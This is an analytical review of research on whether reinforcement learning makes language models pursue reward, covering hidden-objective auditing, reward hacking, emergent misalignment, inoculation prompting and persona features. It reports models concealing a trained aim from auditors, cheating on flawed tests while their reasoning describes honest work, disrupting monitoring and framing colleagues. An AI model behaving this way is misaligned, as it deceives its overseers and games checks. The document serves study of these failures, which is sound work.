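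The model had acquired what philosophers call a *de dicto* desire, one whose object is whatever fits a description. It aimed to do "what reward models rate highly", not only to put chocolate in recipes and rhymes after poems, and new information about reward models changed what that aim involved. Marks and colleagues define an objective as something a system consistently pursues across many settings, including ones outside its training. By that standard the aim was real, though far from all-consuming, since the model passed up more than half of its chances to exploit the held-back biases.

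Four teams also investigated the finished model without knowing its aim. The model had been trained with RL to conceal the aim, which made the task harder. Three teams had access to the training data and found the invented documents. The fourth could only talk to the model, and after more than 70 researcher-hours it had not found the aim and had identified less than 15% of the related behaviours. Without the data, that team couldn't rule out that somebody had trained each odd behaviour directly. An investigator who sees only o3's outputs is in much the same position.

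### Inside the trained model

Marks and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into separate features, many of which a person can interpret. They found features that were active both on the documents about reward-model biases and when the model exploited a bias in an ordinary reply that never mentioned AI. Across 100 ordinary chat questions, one of these features was active on 96% of the markers that open the Assistant's turn, and another on 91%.

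If the network stores facts about the Assistant at that marker, the biases have become part of how it represents the Assistant. That would fit the persona hypothesis, or at least the view that the aim belonged to the character. But the researchers thought of this interpretation only after seeing the result, and a feature for knowledge about reward models isn't necessarily a feature for wanting to please them. Changing the features changed how likely the biased behaviours were, so the features played some causal role. For some biases, however, turning a feature up made the behaviour *less* likely, and the team couldn't explain why.

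The model's secrecy is a further hint about where the aim was located. When the researchers had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the "user" revealed facts about the biases in 1.2% of transcripts, compared with 0.2% for the Assistant. Both rates are low, but they suggest that different characters shared the knowledge and mainly the Assistant concealed it.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Meta's much larger open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and got more mixed results. They used the same documents but replaced RL with a simpler method that trains on pairs of better- and worse-scoring replies. After this training, the model exploited held-back biases, as Haiku had. When they instead trained it only to imitate high-scoring replies, it exploited those biases less than before. This may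 be because imperfect filtering left in examples where a held-back bias applied but the reply ignored it.

The test with news articles produced a weaker result. Llama copied reward models' new quirks only slightly more than other people's, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped, whereas the difference in Haiku had grown by 11 percentage points over training. Llama may have learned to do what the Oxford study described rather than whatever reward models score highly. These two aims lead to the same behavior for biases in the documents and differ only for new ones.

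Sheshadri and colleagues also found a single feature that was active both when Llama exploited various biases and when it read the documents about them. This fits the new-goal and persona hypotheses, which, unlike the habits hypothesis, predict that one mechanism produces many different behaviours. But in the original Llama the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical material, so it doesn't cleanly represent pleasing reward models. The Assistant's secrecy also spread further in Llama than in Haiku. After training to conceal the aim, Llama hardly ever revealed it, even when writing as the user or as a narrator.

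### Who supplied the description?

The Haiku experiment shows that training can give a language model an aim defined by a description, which the model then applies to cases it never trained on. The experiment doesn't show where such a description would come from in an ordinary training run. Haiku learned from the documents that reward models exist and that their preferences differ from what users want. The replies it imitated came from a model that had read the same documents and been instructed to maximise its reward-model score, so Haiku was also copying a character who already had the aim. A version that went straight from the documents to RL learned the aim too, so imitation wasn't essential, but the documents mattered a great deal.

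The experiment doesn't show that Haiku wanted reward, either. Haiku's aim concerned what reward models in general rate highly, and it acted on that aim in conversations where it had no particular reason to expect a score. An easy test would have been to tell Haiku that nobody would score a conversation, or that developers had stopped using reward models, to check whether it cared about the models' approval or about what that approval led to.

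Marks and colleagues note that a real model's aims may never appear explicitly in its training data. Before the belief experiments, o3 had presumably read about rewards and graders in its pretraining text, but nobody had trained it on thousands of documents about what its grader rewarded. If it came to pursue "whatever earns a good mark", RL must have favoured that goal over narrower ones, such as passing the visible tests, that would have earned much of the same reward.

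## How could reinforcement learning produce a general pursuit of reward?

People often assume that a model trained on rewards will want rewards, much as a dog trained with biscuits wants biscuits. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against this in 2022, under the slogan that reward is not the optimisation target. In the simplest RL methods, each scored output changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as follows:

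change in parameters = learning rate × (score − average score) × ∇ log P(output | prompt)

The last factor is the direction that would make this output more probable. The score only determines how far the parameters move in that direction, or whether they move the opposite way. The score isn't part of the prompt, and the model has no memory of earlier attempts. Unlike a dog that eats a biscuit and remembers it, the model receives nothing to enjoy in this process. A closer comparison is a breeder who keeps the calmest puppies, which makes the breed calm even though no puppy wanted to be kept.

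So a high score in training shows that the model does things that score well, but not whether it has any notion of a score. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an extreme case where a model memorises a table of good actions for every training environment (a type of task together with its grader).

A much cleverer model might not care about reward either. One commenter under the post imagines an agent whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The agent might plan far ahead and threaten to kill the user for not exercising, while treating the reward formula as a fixed fact about the world. This would be catastrophic, but it would not involve the agent seizing control of its own reward signal.

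The argument is more complicated for some systems. Many RL methods train a second network to predict reward, and if that network shares parameters with the one that acts, the shared parameters will carry information about expected reward. A few systems take a target reward as an input. But a network can contain a prediction of its reward without pursuing that reward.

### How training can reinforce thoughts about reward

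Turner's argument allows that a model could come to want reward, but it implies that this desire would have to arise like any other learned pattern, by leading to outputs that score well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes this process using two factors: how much a pattern of thought causes behaviour that gets the pattern selected, and how likely the pattern was to begin with.

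Suppose a model working on a coding task happens to write that the hidden tests probably include an empty list. It writes code that handles that case, and the code passes. Training then raises the probability of the whole output, including the remark about the tests. After enough episodes like this, the model may think about tests whenever it codes, and perhaps about graders on any task.

This can happen even when the model behaves well. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that sees it could hard-code the answers to some tests, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and refrains. If the honest solution passes, RL reinforces the reasoning about graders along with the honest code. Reward-seeking could therefore spread during a run with very little reward hacking, which would fit what Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw in the o3 run.

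But RL reinforces a thought about the user's needs just as strongly if it leads to the same code. The research group Geodesic built a small mathematical model of this kind of competition. The model chooses among a few strategies, and at each step training pushes on a strategy in proportion to

current probability × (its reward − average reward)

If two strategies earn the same top reward, the second factor is the same for both, so the strategy that was more common at the start is reinforced more and its lead grows. Geodesic applied the same mathematics to motives, using an aligned motive and a misaligned one that produced identical behaviour in training but different behaviour outside it. Runs that started with different mixtures of the two had indistinguishable training curves, but only the run in which the aligned motive was more common at the start produced a model that behaved well afterwards.

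If a hack earns more reward than an honest attempt, training eventually favours the hack, even if honest attempts grow faster at first. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts at a task succeed 80% of the time and a hack always works. Suppose, using invented starting values, that the model makes an honest attempt 10% of the time, hacks 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. The average reward is 0.09. The push on honest attempts is 0.10 × 0.71 = 0.071, and the push on hacking is 0.01 × 0.91 = 0.009, so honest attempts grow about eight times as fast. But once the failures have gone and the model is 99% honest and 1% hacking, the average reward is 0.802. Honest attempts now earn slightly less than average, so every further step moves the model towards the hack.

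That is the outcome when training follows the average exactly. In simulations with small random samples, some runs happened to try the hack early and settled on it, even from starting points where the average predicted honesty throughout. Geodesic stresses that none of this is proof about language models, but it cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) in which RL on models deliberately built from a mixture of motives led to similar learning.

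By the same reasoning, RL won't replace a goal of helping with a goal of getting reward if both produce the same outputs. The goal of getting reward must either be stronger when RL begins or lead to outputs that earn more reward.

### Why varied training might favour one general pattern

*Physics of RL* proposes a way in which it could earn more. It sorts each of a model's attempts at a task into two kinds, according to whether the model reasons about getting reward and acts on that reasoning. The expected reward in one environment is then

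R = p × S + (1 − p) × L

Here p is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, S is the average reward of such attempts, and L is the average reward of all other attempts. The post calls S the reward-seeking skill and L the local skill, because local skill consists of rules of thumb that work in one environment and may be useless in the next.

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, and the post tracks each of them on a log-odds scale, where p becomes log(p / (1 − p)). If training follows the gradient of R, the log-odds change at these rates:

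- for p, a × p(1 − p) × (S − L)
- for S, b × p × S(1 − S)
- for L, c × (1 − p) × L(1 − L)

The constants a, b and c, which the post calls learnabilities, set how fast each quantity can change. Reward-seeking becomes more common whenever it earns more reward than the local skill. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, so a strategy stops improving if the model stops using it.

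Reward-seeking can outcompete a local skill in a single environment in two ways. It may start with a higher average reward and stay ahead because the local skill improves slowly. Or it may start with the same average reward but improve faster. The second route seems plausible for a capable model, because reasoning about what the grader rewards could help it find good strategies sooner.

The variety of environments matters because what the model learns in one can carry over to others. If there are N equally similar environments, and a fraction k of what the model learns in one also applies in each of the others, the learning rate a becomes a × (1 + (N − 1)k). The rates b and c change in the same way, with their own fractions. If reasoning about graders carries over well and local tricks hardly do, adding environments speeds up learning to reason about graders but barely affects how fast the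 model learns local tricks.

An example with invented numbers shows how sharp the effect can be. Reward-seeking begins as 1% of attempts and earns 60% of the available reward, while the local skill initially earns 20%. All the learnabilities are 1. Reward-seeking reasoning carries over completely, and local skill doesn't carry over at all. To simplify the arithmetic, the reward-seeking skill stays at 60%.

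In one environment, the log-odds of the local skill initially rise at a rate of 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.158, and those of reward-seeking at 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.4 ≈ 0.004. The local skill rises 40 times faster and will soon reach 60% itself, after which reward-seeking gives no further advantage. With 60 environments, the rate for reward-seeking is 60 times larger, about 0.24, so it rises faster than the local skill.

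Dividing the rate for p by the rate for L removes time and leaves an equation with an exact solution. By the time the local skill catches up, the quantity log(p / (1 − p)) − 1/p has risen by about 1.86 × N. It starts at −104.6, which gives the following results.

| Number of environments | Share of attempts that seek reward when the local skill catches up |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02% |
| 50 | about 10% |
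| 60 | over 99.9% |

In the last case, the local skill gets so few attempts to improve that it would take an extremely long time to catch up. The example slightly understates how well reward-seeking would do, because it fixes that skill at 60% when it would also improve with practice.

The tipping point is at about 55 environments. If reward-seeking starts ten times rarer, at 0.1% of attempts, the tipping point rises to about 540. *Physics of RL* reports the same kind of relationship, which it calls a scaling law. The rarer the reasoning is at first, the more varied the training has to be before it takes over, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. The post also reports simulations of up to 10,000 environments that differed in their starting values and in how similar they were to one another. The pattern held, provided that reward-seeking earned more on average than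 local skills and carried over at least as well.

The argument depends mostly on those provisos. The model also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does nothing for the reward-seeking skill. The post acknowledges that this is unrealistic, since a language model that has worked out what the grader rewards still has to write the program. Relaxing the assumption could make reward-seeking either more or less likely to take over. If reward-seeking attempts can borrow ordinary skills, as a footnote suggests, reward-seeking should take over more easily. But one commenter points out that if reward-seeking only draws on ordinary skill, training shouldn't favour it, because the extra reasoning takes effort and adds little, and the equations don't account for that effort.

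Another weakness is that reward-seeking isn't the only general pattern that training could favor. The same commenter notes that arithmetic also carries over between environments. So do reading the instructions carefully and trying to do what the user asked. More variety should favor all of these over narrow tricks. Reward-seeking would have an advantage over helpfulness only where graders reward something that the instructions don't ask for, such as satisfying a faulty test. With perfect graders, the two would earn about the same reward, and Geodesic's model suggests that training would then favor whichever was more common. For a model that has already had some training as an assistant, that is presumably helpfulness. So on this account, a general pursuit of reward requires flawed grading as well as variety, or at least grading that a model can satisfy faster by thinking about how it is graded.

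The mathematical model also doesn't specify whether reward-seeking belongs to a character. Puria (2026) restates the framework in *Puria's Shortform* in terms of motivations that a language model may act on, and notes that these can be nested inside one another. So p could be the probability that the language model plays a character who games tests, or the probability that it acts on an aim no character has, and the equations would be identical. At most, they explain why a general pattern might outcompete a long list of tricks, which counts against the habits hypothesis when training is varied enough.

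### Measuring these pressures in language models

*Physics of RL* recommends testing its assumptions on simple language models whose starting values researchers can set. Two later works instead tried to measure directly what makes a trait spread during RL.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, start from the Price equation, which biologists use to track a trait's average across generations. They treat a model's possible outputs as the population. Let s be the amount of a trait in an output, T the average amount, and ω the factor by which one training step multiplies that output's probability. Then

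change in T = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

The covariance, called the selection term, is positive when outputs with more of the trait become more probable. The other term, transmission, accounts for changes in how much of the trait the same output has. It is zero for any trait visible in the output, because a flattering reply is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

A trait can spread in this way even if no grader checks for it, as long as it is more common in high-scoring outputs. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They confirmed the mathematics in a small system with 8,192 possible prompt–action pairs, where a trait became more common if it correlated positively with quality and less common if it correlated negatively. A trait that appeared in no output could not change in frequency.

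They then trained a very small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included someone's suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers tracked how much a wrong suggestion swayed the model. The running sum of the covariance estimates closely matched the changes they measured.

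This experiment didn't measure reward-seeking, but reward-seeking could spread in the same way. If a grader checks only the final code, and remarks about the grader appear more often in the reasoning of attempts that pass, training will make those remarks more common.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) is the more ambitious of the two. Its co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The team verified the framework empirically across RL pipelines and models, whereas *Physics of RL* has not been tested on real training.

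Even if we can measure these pressures, they may not favour reward-seeking, and they apparently didn't in at least one open model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the belief experiments of Højmark and colleagues on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the growth in reward-seeking. This was a project for a training course, so it may have missed a small effect. Olmo's training may also have been too short or too uniform to produce reward-seeking. But that explanation is hard to test, because nobody has yet estimated how much variety a given model would need. Until someone does, the toy model is consistent with the results whether or not a model becomes a reward-seeker.

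### Goals in networks that had no characters

The models discussed so far all began with pretraining. Networks trained by RL alone, like those that mastered chess and Go, show what training can do when there are no characters from pretraining to select.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used RL to train small image-processing networks to navigate mazes. An agent earned a point for reaching an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, and lost a tenth of a point for each step that didn't reach it. Some agents had one goal throughout, while others trained on one object and then on another. They then put each of 108 agents into mazes containing two objects, often a pair it had never had to choose between, and recorded which object it went to first.

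Training did not require the agents to have sensible preferences in these mazes, but they did. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a single score to every object. In about 90% of the pairs held back from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. An agent trained on one object generally also sought others that shared its features, and shape usually mattered more than colour.

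RL can therefore create something that behaves much like a goal, even without a character to supply it. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) shows this happening in an agent trained to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it formed a reliable habit of heading for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. It didn't act as if the cheese were its goal until the final phase, when it went straight to the cheese wherever it was.

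But these agents learned to seek crosses and cheese, not reward. It is hard to see how they could have learned to seek reward, since their input was a picture of a maze and contained nothing that represented a score. A language model differs because pretraining has already given it concepts of graders, marks and tests. RL could attach an aim to one of those concepts without drawing on a character who has that aim. This is probably the most credible version of the new-goal hypothesis, though it still relies on concepts from pretraining.

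Brown and Young's two-stage agents also show how an earlier goal affects a later one. After the second stage, agents still placed some value on features they had learned to value in the first, even when the second goal didn't include them. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more, and they valued the second goal's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. For example, an agent that first learned to seek red crosses and then black crosses would tend to care more about crosses and learn little about black. Reversing the order of the two stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

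The researchers devised a method called latent policy gradients to predict such effects. It represents an agent's goals as a few numbers that determine its preferences, and simulates how those numbers would change if each stage of training pushed them towards higher reward. The method accurately predicted the agents' choices, including for kinds of training sequence that the researchers had not used to fit it.

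If something similar happens in language models, RL may strengthen a network's existing inclination to please examiners, which may then prevent a separate aim at reward from forming. But coloured shapes are very different from characters, so the mazes may be a poor guide to language models. Agents in these mazes could also keep an old goal after training stopped rewarding it, so a model might equally keep a wish to help users alongside a newer wish for reward.

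### Is reinforcing a rare pattern creation or selection?

RL can only reinforce outputs that the model produces. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that the same is true of motives, because a motive that never influences an attempt never gets a score. Taken at face value, this means that RL only selects from what was already in the starting model.

However, a language model gives every string of text a probability above zero. In that sense the starting model already contains every output that any later model could write, including long plans to please a grader written in an invented language. It is therefore true that RL only selects among these outputs, but we can't infer from this what pretraining taught the model. Similarly, under the Price equation, every change in a trait visible in the output would count as selection, even if training had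 produced behavior that nobody had ever seen in a model.

In practice, whether training can reinforce the pattern depends on how rare it was to begin with. A behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts will turn up many times in the first hour of training, but one that appears once in a trillion attempts will almost certainly not turn up in a run of ten million, unless training can approach it gradually. For example, if a behaviour has six steps and the model takes each one 1% of the time given the ones before, the chance of all six together is 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion. But if each step earns a little extra reward, the model needs only about 100 attempts to come across the first. Once that step is common, it needs about another 100 to find the second, and so on, for a total of around 600.

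Natural selection produced eyes this way. At each step it only selected among variants that already existed, but early ancestors had no eyes. So whether a process counts as selection or creation can depend on whether one looks at a single step or the whole history.

The gradual route requires every step to increase reward, and often some steps don't. In the arithmetic game of Khalifa and colleagues, most of the models that started RL without imitation training never learned to cheat, although cheating would have increased their reward from the start. A little imitation training made Qwen2.5-7B able to cheat, and RL then amplified the cheating.

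*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a toy project, gives a case that is harder to classify. A small Qwen model set its own rewards, from 0 to 9, for its answers to questions that were mostly about itself. Across 60 runs from the same starting point, with the same prompts in the same order, the resulting models all differed somewhat. When asked directly, the original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Trained versions claimed identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China, and one began to declare that its own answers deserved full marks. Training had therefore made common a behaviour that was too rare to observe in the original. The behaviour was new to this assistant, but it drew on familiar content, since Llama and guardian angels both appear in pretraining text.

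The same could be true of reward-seeking, and outputs alone may not reveal it. Suppose a model writes the same correct program before and after RL, at first because a user needs it and later because a grader will approve. No output has become more or less probable, so a measure of visible behaviour would show no change. A measure of the model's motive would show one, which would appear in the transmission term of the Price equation. That would be the clearest case of RL creating an aim rather than selecting one. Soubki and colleagues' experiment on internal traits couldn't have detected it, because they froze the part of the network they measured, which makes the transmission term zero by design.

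Reward-seeking in o3 probably began earlier than anyone has looked. Even the early checkpoint often aimed its final action at a grader on tests designed to elicit this behavior. The pattern was already common by then, so any effect the rest of the run had on it was to amplify or refine it. Finding out where it came from would require running the same tests on the model before any RL. Olmo 3 is open enough to allow that comparison, but vigji found no growth in reward-seeking there to explain.

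## Does the evidence fit a trained reward-hacker character?

If RL mostly amplified a pattern that o3 already had, pretraining may have supplied that pattern in the form of a character. The argument is that a rewarded output is evidence about who the Assistant is, since some characters are more likely than others to produce it. Traits are also correlated in text by and about people, so a network that predicts such text well will use one trait to predict others. Rewarding a model for cheating should therefore make the Assistant more like people who cheat, even in ways that no grader scored.

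Marks and colleagues cite a harmless example of traits going together. Researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, and it then said that the United States has 38 states. The two traits are related only because a person who used those names would probably have been writing in the nineteenth century, when the country had 38 states.

Emergent misalignment is the harmful version. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws that nobody had asked for. The models then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate wrong answers to 6,000 questions in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. One model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested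 robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

Training on subtly wrong advice damaged models slightly more than training on absurd advice, and the models trained on absurd advice gave more satirical answers. This makes sense if training shifts the Assistant towards the kind of person who would give such advice, because someone who tells people never to see a doctor may well be joking.

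The same team then used RL on o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Misalignment spread even though a score is a single number, which gives a model much less to learn a character from than the thousands of words it would imitate. Wang and colleagues take this as a hint that RL was using a representation the network already had. Some of the resulting models referred in their reasoning to a "bad boy persona" or to characters from well-known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

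### When the prompt asks for the bad behaviour

If training works by changing what the evidence implies about the Assistant, training on the same output should have different effects in different contexts. Marks and colleagues compare this to raising a child, who learns to bully when praised for bullying but learns to act when praised for playing a bully in a school play.

Suppose, for illustration, that a malicious character hides a flaw in a program half the time and a helpful one does so 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each program with a hidden flaw then multiplies the odds that the Assistant is malicious rather than helpful by 50. If the user asked for a flawed program, both characters will nearly always supply one, so the program is almost no evidence about which of them the Assistant is.

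Inoculation prompting puts this into practice. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including one of reward hacking. They placed the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and left it out when testing. Misalignment fell sharply for all three datasets, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour. For the insecure-code dataset, a control prompt that mentioned writing code but not the flaws didn't reduce misalignment.

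Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, tested the method on cheating. They trained a small Qwen model entirely on cheats, programs that passed the visible test but failed others. The model cheated less afterwards and wrote more correct solutions when the training prompts had asked for such programs than when they had not. With two of the four prompts, it ended up better than it had been before training.

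The persona argument predicts these results, but inoculation also works on behaviours that have little to do with character. Tan and colleagues trained a model to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later replied in English, often still in capitals. Wichers and colleagues used restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance went with a high rating. Telling the model during training to rate such reviews higher made it rely less on that false pattern later, and it is hard to see what kind of character the pattern could have suggested.

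Tan and colleagues suggest a simpler mechanism, in which the prompt makes the trait less surprising and so leaves less for training to change. If a model shows a trait with probability p, training it to imitate one example raises the trait's log-odds in proportion to 1 − p. A prompt that raises p from 1% to 90% cuts that factor from 0.99 to 0.10. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally inoculated better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, no prompt drew out any cheating before training.

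Surprise can explain why a model learns little from an example it expected, but not why training on flawed code without the prompt should lead to talk of taking over the world. Explaining that still requires some learned link between the two, and traits that go together in people are a natural candidate. So emergent misalignment supports the persona argument more strongly than inoculation does.

One of the three datasets in the first inoculation paper is a problem for this view, or at least for its power to predict. The dataset contains nothing worse than unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, yet it also produced some emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues propose that the model "perceives" malign intent in these answers. Perhaps the answers resemble those of someone trying to annoy people. But few people would have guessed that in advance, and if a suitable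 character can be found for any result after the fact, finding one here is little evidence for the view.

Inoculation may also hide a bad character instead of preventing one. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt resembled the one used in training. Even a prompt with the opposite meaning could trigger the misbehavior. Inoculated models that had trained on their own outputs, as models do in RL, misbehaved less but still sometimes did. Diluting the bad data with good data also hid misalignment. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% of the same questions when it had to format its answers as Python strings.

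Dubiński and colleagues describe such models as having "conditional personas". Their results are a reason for caution about null results in reward hackers, because a model that learned to cheat in a distinctive programming environment might show related traits mainly in prompts that look like that environment.

### Finding the character inside the network

Emergent misalignment could in principle create a new disposition that only resembles a villain. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into features, on the pretrained version of GPT-4o and got 2.1 million features. They applied it to the model before and after training on bad data, picked 1,000 features whose activity had risen strongly, and artificially turned each one up to see what it did.

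One feature had by far the clearest effect. It is most active on pretraining text that quotes morally questionable characters, so the researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers like those of a comically evil character, and turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other strong features related to sarcasm.

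In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Turning up a single feature could make an aligned model misbehave in up to 62% of its answers. The researchers then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for text that activated the features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

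Marks and colleagues summarise research on "persona vectors", which are directions in a network's activity that correspond to personality traits such as evil and sycophancy (flattery or excessive agreement). Activity shifts along the same vector whether a prompt or further training brings out the trait, as one would expect if training selects among traits the model can already portray. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that these directions form early in pretraining and that the early versions still steer the finished assistant. The Assistant also has a precursor in the pretrained network. Lu and colleagues (2025), whose work Marks and colleagues also describe, found a direction that tracks how Assistant-like a model is being. In the pretrained network, this direction seems to represent helpful, professional people.

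This is good evidence that post-training reuses characters, but weaker evidence that it uses nothing else. The few features that researchers have found only in post-trained models mostly concern behaviours such as refusing requests or answering questions about the model's emotions. But new features may be harder to interpret than inherited ones, and some methods are biased towards finding inherited ones. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the pretrained network, so it probably would not have isolated a feature that developed only later.

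The character that emerges from bad data is also less consistent than the word "character" suggests. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a Qwen model on six kinds of bad data and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. The versions trained on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice picked "misaligned" in at least 96% of runs. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice picked "aligned" every time, although they also gave many harmful answers. The insecure-code version recognised its own harmless answers 97% of the time, but its own very harmful ones only 14%.

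The persona argument can also explain a model that behaves harmfully but claims to be good, because a villain who claims to be good is a stock character too. But then a model's statements about itself can't count as evidence against the argument. Weckauff and colleagues note that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be. In a preliminary analysis, they also found that the network represents harmful behaviour and self-assessment almost independently.

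Another possibility is that harmful training damages a model's ability to portray characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose an endpoint of the rating scale in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code, and 73% after training on insecure code. Training on insecure code also made its answers in the same role less stable, with no clear decline in its general knowledge. Some of what looks like a new personality might therefore be a reduced ability to portray any personality. However, the secure-code figure suggests that much of the change comes from this kind of fine-tuning in general. Nobody seems to have run the test on models that learned to reward hack.

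### From cheating on code to other misbehaviour

If the persona argument is right, a model rewarded for cheating during RL on exploitable tasks should become worse in other ways. Anthropic reported in 2025 that this happened in its own production environments, where, as Golechha and colleagues summarise the result, models that learned to reward hack became emergently misaligned. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the misalignment disappeared when the researchers used pretraining-style documents to break the conceptual link between reward hacking and bad behaviour. This strongly supports the argument, because the documents changed what cheating implied about the cheater while the model still learned to cheat.

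Outsiders could not check this directly without Anthropic's models and training environments. Golechha and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore repeated the experiment with four open models: the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20b and 120b. The researchers trained the models on difficult programming problems whose tests had three known flaws. A model earned most of its reward when the tests passed, whether or not it had solved the problem.

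In one version, the prompt described the flaws and told the model not to exploit them, but all four models learned to do so in most runs. In the other version, the prompt didn't mention the flaws, but the researchers had first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents describing the flaws. In this version, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did.

The researchers measured misalignment with several tests, including whether a model will disrupt its own monitoring and whether it will frame a colleague. They replaced the original graders with a stricter one because the old ones had counted confused or evasive answers as misaligned. The table gives results for runs without the penalty described later.

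| How the model learned of the flaws | Model | Average score | Open-ended questions | Disrupting monitoring | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Olmo 7B | 4.0% | 2.1% | 1% | 18% |
| Prompt | GPT-OSS 20b | 4.1% | 1.3% | 18% | 4% |
| Prompt | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 1.2% | 7% | 27% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 2.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 3.5% | 10% | 39% |
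| Documents | Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 2.1% | 9% | 25% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 2.7% | 15% | 15% |

The averages also include a fourth test, made up of questions about alignment. The averages seem to understate the effect, because they equal the sum of the four scores divided by six, as though two tests the researchers dropped had counted as zeros. Dividing by four would raise the highest average from 12.8% to about 19%, though one test accounts for most of that average either way.

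A misconfigured set of runs, which combined the documents with the hints in the prompt, produced the most extreme examples of misalignment. In one run, Olmo 7B framed a colleague 71% of the time. But average misalignment was not notably higher, and GPT-OSS 120b ended significantly less misaligned than it started.

Golechha and colleagues trained comparison models the same way on problems without the flaws, to separate the effect of cheating from the effect of RL. In the version with documents, Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned after learning to cheat than its comparison model was. The evidence is weaker for Olmo 7B, because its comparison model also became slightly more misaligned.

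The scores may be low partly because these models are hard to shift. Training Olmo 32B on the insecure code that first revealed emergent misalignment raised its average score by only about 4 points, so the effect of learning to cheat was reasonably large by comparison.

### Silent cheating and unclear inoculation

In RL, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the model maximises

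reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the trained model's output probabilities differ from the starting model's, and β sets how strongly training penalizes the difference. With β at 0.02, Olmo 32B learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt. With no penalty, it reasoned openly about the cheat and showed more misalignment. The penalty may have discouraged reasoning that the starting model would almost never have written.

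Golechha and colleagues suspect that silent cheating reflects memorised tricks, which would explain why it led to less misalignment. One reader tried something similar on a published checkpoint by deleting its reasoning, and it still cheated in all 20 samples, which looks like a habit. The difference in misalignment isn't consistent across models, however, since Olmo 7B with hints in the prompt averaged 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% with it. Misleading reasoning could also make misalignment harder for a grader to detect.

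Inoculation did not clearly work either. The researchers ran RL on Olmo 7B six times, changing only the end of the prompt. Two endings permitted or requested hacking, two discouraged it, and the other runs had a neutral ending or none. If the persona argument is right, permitting hacking should reduce misalignment, but the models that disrupted monitoring and framed a colleague most often had been trained with an inoculation prompt. These runs used the penalty of 0.02, and the researchers describe the results only as less clear than Anthropic's, so this is weak evidence against the argument.

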